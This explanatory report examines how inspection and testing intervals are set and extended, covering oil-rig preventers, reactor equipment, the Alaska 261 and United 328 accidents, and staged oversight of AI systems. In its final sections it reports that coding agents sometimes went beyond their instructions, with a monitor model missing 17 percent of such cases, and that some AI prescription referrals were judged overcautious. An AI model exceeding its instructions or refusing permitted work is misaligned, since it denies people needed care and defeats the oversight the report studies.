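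The earlier studies fit this conclusion better than the newer reports do. In the newer reports, the periodic test found more failures than any other method except the tests before and at installation. Those installation tests would continue under either limit, so their results are little help in choosing the interval. Among failures that appeared after installation, the periodic test found 4 of 23 in the earlier studies and 11 of 31 in the newer reports. Grabaskas and colleagues warn that the newer reports are hard to interpret because operators described failures inconsistently and seldom gave the reason for a test.

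Rigs under the 14-day limit tested about every 11 days, and the study's cost estimate assumed they would test every 18 days under a 21-day limit. With the longer interval, a seal failure between tests would go undetected for an average of nine days instead of five and a half, or 64 percent longer.

In the study's reliability model, reduced wear offsets this effect. The model takes the number of pressure cycles that seals can survive from a manufacturing standard. The standard requires at least 28 cycles for annular preventers, which squeeze a ring of rubber around the pipe, and at least 52 for pipe rams, which close on it from both sides. Over 180 days on a well, the longer interval slightly raised the average PFD of the rams and lowered that of the annular preventers. Both changes were within the margin of error, and Grabaskas and colleagues describe the effect on reliability as minimal.

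The standard gives a minimum for new designs, and operators normally replace seals long before the seals reach it, so there is little evidence of how quickly tests wear seals out. In Colombo's calculation, which left out damage from pressure tests, a longer test interval clearly raised the probability of failure on demand (PFD). The disagreement is mainly about how much damage a test does.

All the failure data also came from rigs that followed the 14-day limit. This is less of a problem than it was for the 200 actuators with new grease. A pressure test does not renew the seal, so the records include seals that had been in service for months. The records still cannot confirm the model's forecast for a 21-day schedule. Grabaskas and colleagues suggest pilot programmes with longer intervals to provide the missing evidence.

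BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019) revised the testing requirements in the same month that Argonne National Laboratory dated its study, *Examination of Blowout Preventer Pressure Test Frequency* (2019). The trade magazine JPT reported that operators could test every 21 days if they had a system for predicting failures and studied the causes of repeated ones. The rule does not appear to be a simple endorsement of Argonne's findings. BSEE's copy of the study now carries a notice that it was posted online by mistake, was meant only for peer review and does not represent the agency's policy.

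The limit is still 14 days for most parts of the preventer, and 30 for the blind shear rams, which cut the pipe and seal the well. According to eCFR's *What are the BOP system testing requirements?*, current to August 2026, an operator that wants a 21-day limit needs continuous monitoring of the control system's sensors, an analysis of how failures could spread, and a system for tracking failures and identifying repeated ones. The operator must send BSEE the data every quarter. BSEE can require more frequent tests if the preventer performs badly.

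The quarterly reports could supply the evidence that Argonne lacked. However, operators with good monitoring may also have better maintenance, so their results would not show that other rigs could safely do the same.

BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), a February proposal on reporting and recordkeeping, would give operators 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a blowout preventer failure, according to Harvard EELP's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that the Interior Department finished merging its two offshore bureaus in July, and that critics said the merger reversed reforms made after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

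### Self-diagnostics in digital equipment

Another reason to test less often is that digital equipment can check itself continuously. Muhlheim and colleagues discuss the Eagle-21, a digital system that processes sensor signals and helps determine whether to shut down a reactor. It compares its measurements with a precise reference and corrects them if they drift. It can also put a channel into a safe state when it detects a fault.

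Muhlheim and colleagues propose three ways to use such features:

- If the extension adds little risk even without the self-checks, the plant uses them only to monitor the equipment afterwards.
- If the added risk is too high, the plant's risk model can take credit for failures that the self-checks find and staff repair quickly.
- If that is still not enough, the plant can split the test into parts and extend the interval only for some of them.

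They tried the method on records from one plant that proposed to extend the interval between certain tests of a digital system from 184 days to 18 months. The plant calculated that this would increase core damage frequency by less than one in 100 million per year, so the first approach was enough. The increase was small partly because operators and a separate backup system could still shut the reactor down, so the figure depends on the rest of the plant as well as on the digital system.

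The system's self-checks or its operators had found more than 90 percent of its recorded failures. Ten events looked like measurement drift. Seven of them came from the test equipment, and the self-checks had found the other three.

Muhlheim and colleagues could not calculate the diagnostic coverage, the share of possible failures that the self-checks can detect, because the design information was proprietary to the manufacturer. The 90 percent figure includes failures that operators noticed and omits any that neither the self-checks nor the manual tests could find, so it cannot be used in place of diagnostic coverage.

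They also estimated that undetected drift occurs less than once per million reactor-hours. No such events were on record, so they divided half an event by the operating time. The 95 percent upper bound is six times the estimate. If the estimate were exactly one per million reactor-hours, the upper bound would be about one event every 19 reactor-years.

Suppose the self-checks find 90 percent of dangerous failures almost at once and the manual test finds the rest. Extending the manual test interval from 184 days to 18 months would roughly triple the PFD due to the remaining 10 percent of failures. The total PFD would still be about 70 percent lower than for equipment tested every 184 days without self-checks. An owner replacing old analogue equipment could therefore test less often and still be safer, but a plant that already has the digital system would lose some protection by extending the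 interval.

The self-checks can fail too. Muhlheim and colleagues say that a plant that wants to replace tests with self-checks should verify the self-checks periodically or show that their failures would be obvious. They do not settle how to model software faults that could disable several functions at once. Self-checks are most useful for random hardware faults and drift, so they give an owner less reason to drop a test that exercises the whole chain from sensor to circuit breaker.

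### Choosing components for longer intervals

Owners usually extend the intervals of components with good records, which makes later results hard to interpret. Suppose 100 identical pumps each fail once in 20 years on average. After ten years, about 61 will have had no failures, and the owner extends their intervals. In the next ten years these 61 pumps should have about 30 failures, even if the extension has no effect. An owner who compared these pumps' two decades might wrongly blame the longer interval for the increase.

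Comparing the 61 pumps with the others can produce the opposite mistake if some pumps are more reliable than others. Suppose half of the 100 fail at a rate of 2 percent a year and half at 8 percent. About 63 will have no failures in ten years, including most of the more reliable pumps, and their average failure rate will be 4.1 percent a year, compared with 6.5 percent for the rest. If extending the interval raised the failure rate of the 63 by half, to 6.2 percent, they would still appear slightly more reliable than the pumps with the original interval.

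In a fairer comparison, the owner would randomly choose half of all the pumps that qualify for an extension to receive the longer interval and keep the other half on the old one. With only 63 pumps, it might take many years to detect a 50 percent increase in failures, so several plants would need to pool their results. The comparison would also have to run long enough for any slow wear to appear. It should record both the number of failures and how long each one stayed hidden.

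## Accidents in which the inspection interval was too long

Slow wear may take years to show up in a comparison of failure rates. In January 2000, it caused the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, a McDonnell Douglas MD-83, after the airline had lengthened two maintenance intervals for the part that wore out. The plane was flying from Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, to San Francisco and Seattle when it crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003).

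### The jackscrew on Flight 261

The horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on top of an MD-83's tail, tilts to keep the aircraft level. A long steel screw called a jackscrew moves it by turning inside a nut of softer bronze. The designers expected the nut to wear. Mechanics greased the screw and nut to slow the wear and, less often, measured it by checking how far the worn threads let the screw move. This movement, called end play, is 0.003 to 0.010 inches in a new assembly. The manufacturer expected it to grow by about 0.001 inches per 1,000 flight hours, and airlines had to replace the assembly if end play exceeded 0.040 inches.

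On Flight 261, about 90 percent of the thickness of the nut's threads had worn away before the rest sheared off, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261, N963AS*. The stabilizer jammed during the climb. More than two hours later, the pilots freed it while trying to move it, which sent the aircraft into a dive. They recovered, but about ten minutes later the parts still holding the stabilizer broke and the aircraft became uncontrollable.

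Alaska Airlines had changed both intervals several times since 1985:

| Year | Greasing | Wear check |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 flight hours | 5,000 flight hours |
| 1987 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 26 months (about 6,400 hours) |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 26 months |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 26 months |
| 1996 | 8 months (about 2,550 hours) | 30 months (about 9,550 hours) |
| After the crash | 650 | 2,000 |

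Some of these increases were side effects of other changes. From 1988, mechanics greased the jackscrew at every eighth "A check", a package of routine tasks. When the airline lengthened the A check interval from 125 flight hours to 150 and then 200, the greasing interval rose from 1,000 hours to 1,200 and then 1,600. The wear check was part of every second "C check", a larger package, so its interval also grew when the C check interval did.

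To justify a longer C check interval in 1996, the airline reviewed the maintenance histories of five aircraft from a fleet of just over 40. Two lubrication tasks on other parts of the aircraft had caused enough problems that the airline put them on shorter intervals. Nobody considered the jackscrew wear check separately. This method could keep a task off the longer interval only if the part had already given trouble, and the sample was very small. If 17 aircraft in a fleet of 40 had badly worn jackscrews, a random sample of five would miss all of them about one time in 20.

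The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the FAA, objected that the airline and the FAA had apparently treated the lack of any significant maintenance history for the jackscrew as a sufficient reason to check it less often. It concluded that a lack of history should not, in general, justify a longer interval for a critical task. The airline should have had technical data to show that the change was safe.

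### Calendar months and flight hours

The 1996 extension of the wear check interval from 26 to 30 months was an increase of 15 percent in calendar time but 49 percent in flight hours, which matter because a jackscrew wears with use. (The letter to the FAA gives 55 percent, but the hours it lists work out to 49.) The aircraft were flying about 318 hours a month in 1996, compared with 246 in 1988. At the 1988 rate, 30 months would have been about 7,400 flight hours, so heavier use alone added more than 2,000 hours to the interval.

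The manufacturer recommended a wear check every 30 months or 7,200 flight hours (7,000 in older guidance), whichever came first. Alaska Airlines followed the limit in months but was the only US carrier with no limit in hours. Its greasing interval also had no limit in hours. A calendar limit makes sense for corrosion, which continues while an aircraft is parked. For wear, the owner also needs a limit in hours, just as the American rail rule combines a limit in days with one in tonnage.

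### How the two extensions combined

Mechanics greased the jackscrew ten times between wear checks in 1987, but only three or four times on the 1996 schedule. If they missed one greasing, the nut would run on the same grease for 5,100 hours, up from 1,000 in 1987.

NTSB explains that the longer wear check magnified the danger of the longer greasing interval, because the airline had fewer chances to discover wear from poor lubrication. An invented example shows how. Suppose that grease protects the nut for 1,500 hours, after which end play grows by 0.012 inches per 1,000 hours. The nut has just passed a check at the limit of 0.040, and mechanics then miss the next greasing. Leaving out the slight wear that occurs even with good grease, the results are:

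| Greasing interval | Wear check interval | Hours without good grease | End play at the next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hours | 5,000 hours | 0 | 0.040 inches |
| 500 hours | 9,550 hours | 0 | 0.040 inches |
| 2,550 hours | 5,000 hours | 3,500 | 0.082 inches |
| 2,550 hours | 9,550 hours | 5,050 | 0.101 inches |

The NTSB calculated that the threads begin to slide over each other at about 0.093 inches. In this example, the longer check interval does no harm if mechanics grease the screw often. The longer greasing interval alone causes severe wear, but the 5,000-hour check would still catch it in time. With both intervals extended, the nut fails before the check is due.

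### The last wear check

The accident aircraft had its last wear check in September 1997. A mechanic and an inspector measured 0.040 inches, exactly at the limit, and planned to replace the nut. Three days later, a lead mechanic on another shift crossed out the plan, because the result was within limits, and ordered the check repeated. Five repeat measurements in a row gave 0.033 inches, and the aircraft went back into service.

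The decision complied with the rules, which did not account for how long the nut had to last. Even at the expected rate of wear, end play would rise from 0.033 inches to the 0.040-inch limit in 7,000 hours, and the next check was about 9,550 hours away. This nut also seems to have been wearing faster than expected. If its end play was about 0.007 inches when new, it had grown by 0.026 inches in 17,700 hours, or 0.0015 inches per 1,000 hours. At that rate it would pass the limit in less than 5,000 more hours.

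Airlines did not have to record measurements that were within limits, so they often had only a list of passed inspections. After the crash, the FAA made them report every measurement to the manufacturer.

The next check was due in March 2000, but the aircraft crashed in January, 28 months and nearly 9,000 flight hours after the previous one. The nut must have worn about six times faster than expected to go from 0.040 to 0.093 inches of wear in that time. Under the manufacturer's limit in flight hours, mechanics would have checked it at least 1,800 hours before the crash, when the wear should have been well past the replacement limit. Even so, the investigators considered the manufacturer's interval also too long.

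### The airline's defence

In a statement soon after the crash, Alaska Airlines attributed its longer greasing interval to "demonstrated reliability", according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska*. In its later submission to the NTSB, the airline argued that it checked for wear at every second C check, as the manufacturer recommended, and that the FAA had approved its C-check interval. It also argued that if the wear check was so critical, the manufacturer should have given it an interval that airlines could not change. The airline added that it had not replaced any jackscrews in its first 14 years of flying MD-80s, the family that includes the MD-83.

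The manufacturer's advice does support the airline on greasing. The original design documents called for greasing every 300 to 350 flight hours, and the first maintenance plan for every 600 to 900. In 1996 the manufacturer raised this to 3,600, well above the 2,550 that the airline adopted. An FAA inspector accepted the airline's extension based on the new recommendation. But the industry group behind that recommendation had not considered the earlier interval or analysed the jackscrew separately, and Boeing's design engineers did not know about the change. The chairman of the FAA's review board testified that reliability data from airlines and the manufacturer supported the longer interval. An airline that followed the recommendation was therefore relying partly on other airlines' records, without an engineering analysis of the jackscrew.

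The 14 years without a replacement are also weaker evidence than they seem. At the expected wear rate, a new nut takes about 33,000 flight hours to wear to the limit, or roughly nine to eleven years at the rates the airline flew its aircraft. Many of its aircraft had not flown that long. Most of the record came from years when mechanics greased the jackscrew at least every 1,600 hours, so it is little evidence about an interval of 2,550 hours.

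The airline blamed the wear mainly on a new grease, adopted around the start of 1998. Six jackscrews failed wear checks 18 months or more after the change, and in one laboratory test for the airline, bronze wore three to ten times faster with the new grease. The NTSB's own tests generally showed less wear with it, though the airline disputed the method. The investigators ruled out the grease and concluded that the jackscrew had received too little lubrication.

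### Schedule, workmanship and design

The greasing interval alone probably doesn't explain the wear. US Airways greased its jackscrews every 2,500 hours, as Alaska Airlines did, but inspections after the crash found no reportable problems in its 62 aircraft, according to The Seattle Times. Alaska Airlines had problems in six of its 34 aircraft. At that rate, US Airways would have had about 11. Hawaiian Airlines greased its jackscrews more often, every 1,000 hours, and had problems in three of 15 aircraft. The NTSB traced exceptionally fast wear on one Hawaiian aircraft to blasting grit in the grease.

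There is direct evidence of poor work at Alaska Airlines. The mechanic who last greased the aircraft's jackscrew estimated that the job took about an hour, while Boeing estimated 4.5 person-hours. When investigators asked how he could tell that he had done it properly, he answered, "I don't." According to the FAA, dry residue had plugged the passage that carries grease into the nut, although the airline said that the residue came loose easily and was probably a product of the wear. Two of the airline's other jackscrews had worn badly after only about 10,000 flight hours, and the same two maintenance bases had greased them.

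The wear check was unreliable too. The NTSB compared successive measurements on the same aircraft, which should have agreed closely because little wear was expected between them. The correlations were only 0.55 and 0.42, where 1 means perfect agreement. In 2002, mechanics at two facilities measured almost no end play because they applied force in the wrong direction.

The design left no protection if maintenance failed. The nut had two sets of threads, but both carried load and wore together, so neither was a backup. Boeing's engineers had not treated the loss of all the threads as a reasonably probable single failure.

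NTSB (2002) named insufficient lubrication as the cause of the wear. It listed the two longer intervals, the FAA's approval of them and the lack of a fail-safe mechanism as contributing factors. Boeing's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission* also blamed poor lubrication combined with the longer wear-check interval. Better lubrication, even on the 1996 schedule, or a wear check every 5,000 hours, despite the poor lubrication, would probably have prevented the accident. The longer intervals therefore mattered mainly because they left less time to correct a mistake.

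### Airline rules after the crash

Before the crash, Alaska Airlines could lengthen the interval between periodic checks by up to 10 percent without advance approval from the FAA, as long as it could provide supporting data on request. Eight such increases would more than double the interval. The airline could also extend the intervals for some individual tasks by any amount, up to the manufacturer's recommended interval.

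Within weeks, the FAA required operators of this family of aircraft to grease the jackscrew at least every 650 flight hours and check it for wear at least every 2,000. Mechanics also had to look for metal debris at each greasing. The NTSB thought that even 2,000 hours might be too long. The worst nut from Hawaiian Airlines had worn by 0.015 inches per 1,000 hours. If such a nut had just passed a check with 0.040 inches of end play and mechanics missed the next check, the end play would reach about 0.10 inches by the check after that. The investigators wanted at least two chances to find excessive wear before it became dangerous. The FAA replied that the search for debris already provided extra chances.

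For other parts, the NTSB recommended that the FAA review existing interval extensions and shorten any that lacked an adequate engineering justification. Before changing the interval of a task that could affect a critical component, an airline would have to submit technical data for that task, then get written approval from its FAA inspector and agreement from the agency's engineering office.

Later guidance moved part of the way towards this. Regulators now expect manufacturers to analyse service data for each task before lengthening its recommended interval. In 2018 the FAA also issued Advisory Circular 120-17B, which replaced its 1978 guidance on the reliability programmes airlines use to adjust their own intervals. But an airline with an approved programme can still change many intervals without asking the agency's engineers about each one.

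### The reactor head at Davis-Besse

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, staff inspected the steel head of the reactor vessel at regular intervals but could not see all of it. Tubes for the control rods run through the head, and if one cracks, cooling water containing boric acid can leak out and corrode the steel. An NRC task force reported in 2002 that staff had inspected the head during refuelling shutdowns, about two years apart, through small openings in the structure around it. Acid deposits that earlier cleaning had not removed hid part of the surface. The operator, FirstEnergy, had repeatedly postponed cutting larger openings.

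In 2001, after inspectors found dangerous cracks in similar tubes at another plant, the NRC wanted the most vulnerable reactors inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to wait for its next refuelling shutdown, at the end of March 2002. The NRC had drafted an order to close the plant but accepted a February 16 shutdown as a compromise. In March, workers found a cavity about the size of a football. The acid had gone through more than six inches of steel, and only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the reactor's pressure.

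The 47-day postponement was a serious risk, but it did not cause the cavity. The company estimated that rapid corrosion had been under way for about four years, so the delay accounted for about 3 percent of that time. A thorough cleaning and inspection in 2000, on the existing schedule, would probably have revealed the leak. Nobody found it mainly because the work was poor and access was restricted. The underlying design problem was the tube alloy's tendency to crack.

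FirstEnergy also used the earlier inspections to justify the delay, citing them as evidence that the tubes were not leaking, although inspectors had not had a clear view of the whole head. There were other signs of a leak, including rust that kept clogging air filters inside the containment building, but the plant's staff did not trace it to the head.

### The fan blade on United Flight 328

On February 20, 2021, a fan blade broke in the right engine of United Airlines Flight 328, a Boeing 777, a few minutes after it left Denver for Honolulu. The engine caught fire and pieces of its casing fell on a suburb, but the aircraft landed safely and nobody was hurt.

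Technicians inspected these hollow titanium blades by vibrating them with sound and using a heat-sensitive camera to look for heat from cracks. The inspection interval was 6,500 flights. The broken blade had flown 2,979 flights since its last inspection, less than half the interval.

In its 2023 final report, the NTSB found that the blade had failed from metal fatigue, and blamed both an inspection that had missed faint signs of cracking and an interval that was too long. If the crack was detectable at the last inspection, its warning period was at least 2,979 flights. If it was exactly that long, and inspections were 6,500 flights apart, 54 percent of such cracks would grow from detectable to failure without an inspection in between. After the accident, the FAA required an inspection before the next flight, and the interval fell to 1,000 flights. This gives a crack of that kind at least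 two inspections before it breaks the blade, though a technician could still miss it both times.

Poor inspection had already caused a similar failure in 2018, when a blade broke on another United 777 as it approached Honolulu. An inspector had seen a sign of the crack years earlier but attributed it to the paint, and the engine's manufacturer, Pratt & Whitney, had no formal training programme for the inspection method. The FAA made inspections every 6,500 flights mandatory only after that failure. The design of the engine and its casing made the damage and fire on Flight 328 worse, according to the NTSB, but did not cause the crack.

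### Extensions that did no harm

When investigators study an inspection interval after a failure, almost any interval looks too long, because an inspection shortly before the failure would have found the defect. A fairer test is whether the owner could have known beforehand that the interval was too long.

Alaska Airlines had received a warning about jackscrew wear before the Flight 261 accident. In 1990 another airline reported a jackscrew nut that had worn by 0.0057 inches per 1,000 flight hours, and the manufacturer discussed the case in a 1991 letter that Alaska Airlines received. The letter described the wear as untypical. Alaska Airlines could still have calculated in 1996 that a nut that passed a check at 0.040 inches and then wore at that rate would reach 0.094 inches in 9,550 hours, just beyond the point at which the threads begin to slip.

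Accident reports cannot show how often a longer interval leads to an accident. The report on Flight 261 would have much the same findings whether ten airlines or a thousand had made similar extensions without harm. Accident reports also do not show how many accidents owners avoided by doing less maintenance and so making fewer mistakes. To estimate the risk, regulators would need records of all the extensions, including the uneventful ones, and of the condition of the parts afterwards.

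The FAA's order after the crash produced some of this information. Airlines submitted 3,174 wear measurements from 1,493 aircraft, most of them presumably sound. Airlines took the early measurements after years on their old schedules, so researchers could compare the wear with the old intervals. The comparison would be rough, because the measurements were unreliable and airlines differed in how well they greased the screws.

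## Staged oversight of AI systems in use

Some organisations already check AI systems less closely as they gain experience. Utah lets physicians review fewer of an AI system's prescriptions once they have agreed with enough of them. Taxi companies remove the human monitor from self-driving cars, and programmers stop approving each step a coding agent takes. Developers of the most capable models have to decide how much a model can change before they test it again for dangerous abilities.

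### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah normally lets only licensed clinicians prescribe drugs, but it can agree to suspend such a rule for one company to find out whether the rule should change. An agreement lasts up to a year at first, and the state can extend it twice, by a year each time. In October 2026 Nolla Health began treating mild and moderate acne under one of these agreements. Patients photograph their faces with an app, which scores the acne and picks a cream or gel from a short approved list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages of checking, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients in each:

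1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. For the next 400, the system sends prescriptions on its own, and physicians review all of them afterwards, once a week.
3. After that, physicians review a sample of at least 10 percent each month, plus every case with a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement.

Accounts of the later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third.

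To advance to the next stage, the system must have physicians agree with at least 95 percent of its prescriptions and must not have missed a single "hard stop", a rule that bars it from treating certain patients, such as those who are pregnant or under 18. The state must approve each move, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). If Nolla misses a benchmark, the system stays at its current stage.

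Nolla must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours, and the system returns to the first stage, in which physicians approve every prescription. This tightens oversight much faster than the rule for snubbers, which cuts the interval by at most a third after each bad inspection, but only once somebody has noticed the harm. The state's FAQ doesn't specify how many cases the system must then handle well before physicians can again stop approving every prescription.

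If physicians found no errors in 100 prescriptions, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate would be 3 percent. After 500 it would be 0.6 percent. The benchmark is much looser. It allows five disagreements in 100 prescriptions, which puts the upper bound on the disagreement rate at about 10 percent, or 25 in 500, which puts it at about 7 percent. On 100 prescriptions, a system with a true disagreement rate of 7 percent would still meet the benchmark 29 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 4 percent would fail it 21 percent of the time. Nolla's system may be close to the benchmark, since the company says that clinicians agreed with just over 96 percent of its recommendations before the launch. Disagreement rates don't measure harm, however, because a physician may simply prefer a different cream.

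Hard stops are more like a shutdown valve, because they matter only when an unsuitable patient applies. If 5 of the first 100 patients should be turned away and the system catches all five, the upper bound on its chance of missing one is 45 percent. If it correctly refuses all 25 unsuitable patients among 500, the bound is still 11 percent. Testing the system on made-up patients with a known reason for refusal would give better evidence much faster, and Utah has outside organisations stress-test the system's guardrails.

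In the third stage, the check is weaker when the service writes fewer prescriptions. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians review at least 100 and have a 63 percent chance of seeing an error that affects one prescription in 100. If it writes only 100, they may review ten, and the chance falls to about 10 percent. Requiring a minimum number of reviews as well as a minimum percentage would fix this. Patients also check in weekly, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and these check-ins may reveal a bad reaction before the monthly sample does.

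### The earlier renewal pilots

Utah started with an easier task, the renewal of drugs that a clinician had already prescribed. The first agreement, with a company called Doctronic, dates from October 2025, although its published title is still the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Legion Health followed with a pilot for psychiatric drugs, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes on a separate page. The three schedules compare as follows:

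| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approves first | 250 patients in the original agreement | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Continuing sample | 5–10% a month | Random, monthly | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

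Legion's benchmark gets stricter as physician oversight decreases, and the larger second sample makes it stricter still. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3 percent has a 13 percent chance of passing the first stage of 250 requests, but almost no chance of passing the second stage of 1,000. The second stage can therefore catch a system that passed the first by chance, although by then patients have received the drugs.

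Doctronic's original schedule pooled 191 drugs that had little in common, so 250 renewals would average little more than one per drug. A good record with blood pressure tablets could have let the system renew blood thinners even though physicians had checked few of those renewals. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. If physicians found no errors in those 250, the upper bound on the group's error rate would be 1.2 percent.

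In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter objecting to the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The board wanted the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, but later removed two drugs from the list. Nolla met with the board before launching, and a physician the board chose oversees Nolla's reviews.

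Whether Doctronic's first five months would meet Nolla's 95 percent benchmark depends on how agreement is defined. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and that the first physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two approved. The 91 percent figure would miss the benchmark, while the 97 percent figure would meet it. If only the disputed cases went to a second physician, as the article suggests, the second review could only raise the agreement figure.

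The system referred the other 28 percent of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31 percent of those referrals overcautious. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more cases. Patients might benefit, but the tuned system would differ from the one physicians had checked. The original agreement promises regular updates and does not require Doctronic to restart its count after an update. The state's list of events that return Nolla to full review also doesn't include the release of a new version.

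Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months after the partnership began, so the stages are at least not a formality. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after launch, reports that the state had heard of no serious safety incidents. An outside team had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. A clinician still had to authorise every renewal, so the lack of incidents is only weak evidence of how the system would perform without that check.

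The original agreement does not automatically return Doctronic to an earlier phase if its performance slips. State officials have to decide whether to act. They can ask for more detailed reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the plan is inadequate. They can also end the agreement at any time for any reason.

### Driverless taxis

A self-driving taxi service usually starts with an employee in the car who can intervene. California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial service. In April 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed that companies with ordinary-sized cars complete at least 50,000 test miles before moving up a stage. Even with no crashes, 50,000 miles would only support an upper bound on the crash rate of one per 17,000 miles, whereas American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly every 500,000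 miles. Meeting the minimum therefore shows that a company has some experience, but the evidence for removing the driver has to come mostly from other sources.

Waymo, the largest American operator, reviews the evidence before each new software release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò et al., 2025) describes criteria for such a review, based partly on the company's experience. A new version therefore requires a new safety decision, but does not automatically put a human back in the driver's seat.

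By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. The company reported 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This is good evidence about serious injuries overall. It is weaker evidence about deaths, for which Kalra and Paddock calculated that 275 million miles without a death would be needed. It is also weak evidence about situations the cars rarely encounter.

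Waymo's recalls mostly concern such situations. In December 2023 two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes, because both misjudged how it would move behind a tow truck. This was a common-cause failure, since the two cars ran the same software. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars after some hit gates and chains. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 cars because they might drive past stopped school buses.

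The school district in Austin, Texas, had by then counted 19 such incidents in one school year. At least five came after Waymo said it had updated the software. A fleet can cover millions of miles without meeting many stopped school buses, so total mileage was a poor guide to this fault. Counting how many stopped buses the cars had met, and how often the cars had stopped for them, would have been much more useful. Waymo dealt with all of these recalls by changing the software and kept its cars running without drivers. It also declined the district's request to stay off the roads while children got on and off buses.

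California restored closer checking for Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Three weeks later the state suspended the company's permits to run cars without a driver, but let it keep testing with one. The state also accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, so the suspension was partly a response to the company's conduct. Cruise recalled 950 cars, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year.

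Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. In January 2026 it started running a few cars without an employee alongside the supervised fleet, and said it would increase their share over time. Starting with a few cars limits the harm from a mistake. But Tesla did not announce a mileage or crash rate that the cars had to reach first, so outsiders could not judge whether the cars were ready.

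### Coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It normally asks permission before actions that could do damage, but the user can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use the company's agent, Claude Code. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 percent of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

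The most experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user.) Anthropic attributes this to users shifting from checking every action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the higher interruption rate may partly result from automatic approval. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, while someone on automatic approval has to interrupt the agent to stop one. Turns may also be longer under automatic approval, which gives users more chances to interrupt. The comparison also has a selection problem, because people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. The interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed.

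Each user relies on personal experience to decide when to turn on automatic approval, usually without counting good sessions. No rule sets a required number of good sessions or turns automatic approval off after a mistake or when a new model is released.

Users asked to approve every action may stop reading the requests if they almost always accept them. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's requests. The company's alternative is a second AI model that checks actions and blocks those that look dangerous. In a test, this monitor missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The monitor does not tire with repetition as people do, but its misses may not be independent, so having it check the same action again might add little.

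### Frontier models

AI companies test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Their early safety frameworks set the time between tests partly by "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Like tonnage on a railroad, it measures what is expected to cause the change. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set the interval at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements after training. Google DeepMind's first framework, also from 2024, aimed for a sixfold increase or three months of such progress.

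If effective compute grew tenfold in a year, a doubling would take 3.6 months, a fourfold increase 7.2 months and a sixfold increase 9.3 months. At that pace, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's time limits would usually come first. The time limits also cover improvements that need little computing power, such as giving a model better tools.

None of these three rules lengthens the interval after a reassuring result. That seems right, because the next model is expected to be more capable, and the last model's result is weak evidence about it. The closest mechanical example is a valve that wears, whose best schedule does not lengthen the interval after each passed test.

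Later frameworks rely more on releases and the calendar. OpenAI's April 2025 version covers each frontier model the company plans to release and updates that significantly raise capability. Anthropic's February 2026 policy calls for a risk report every three to six months. Tying tests to release leaves a gap, because a company's staff may use a powerful model for some time before the public can.

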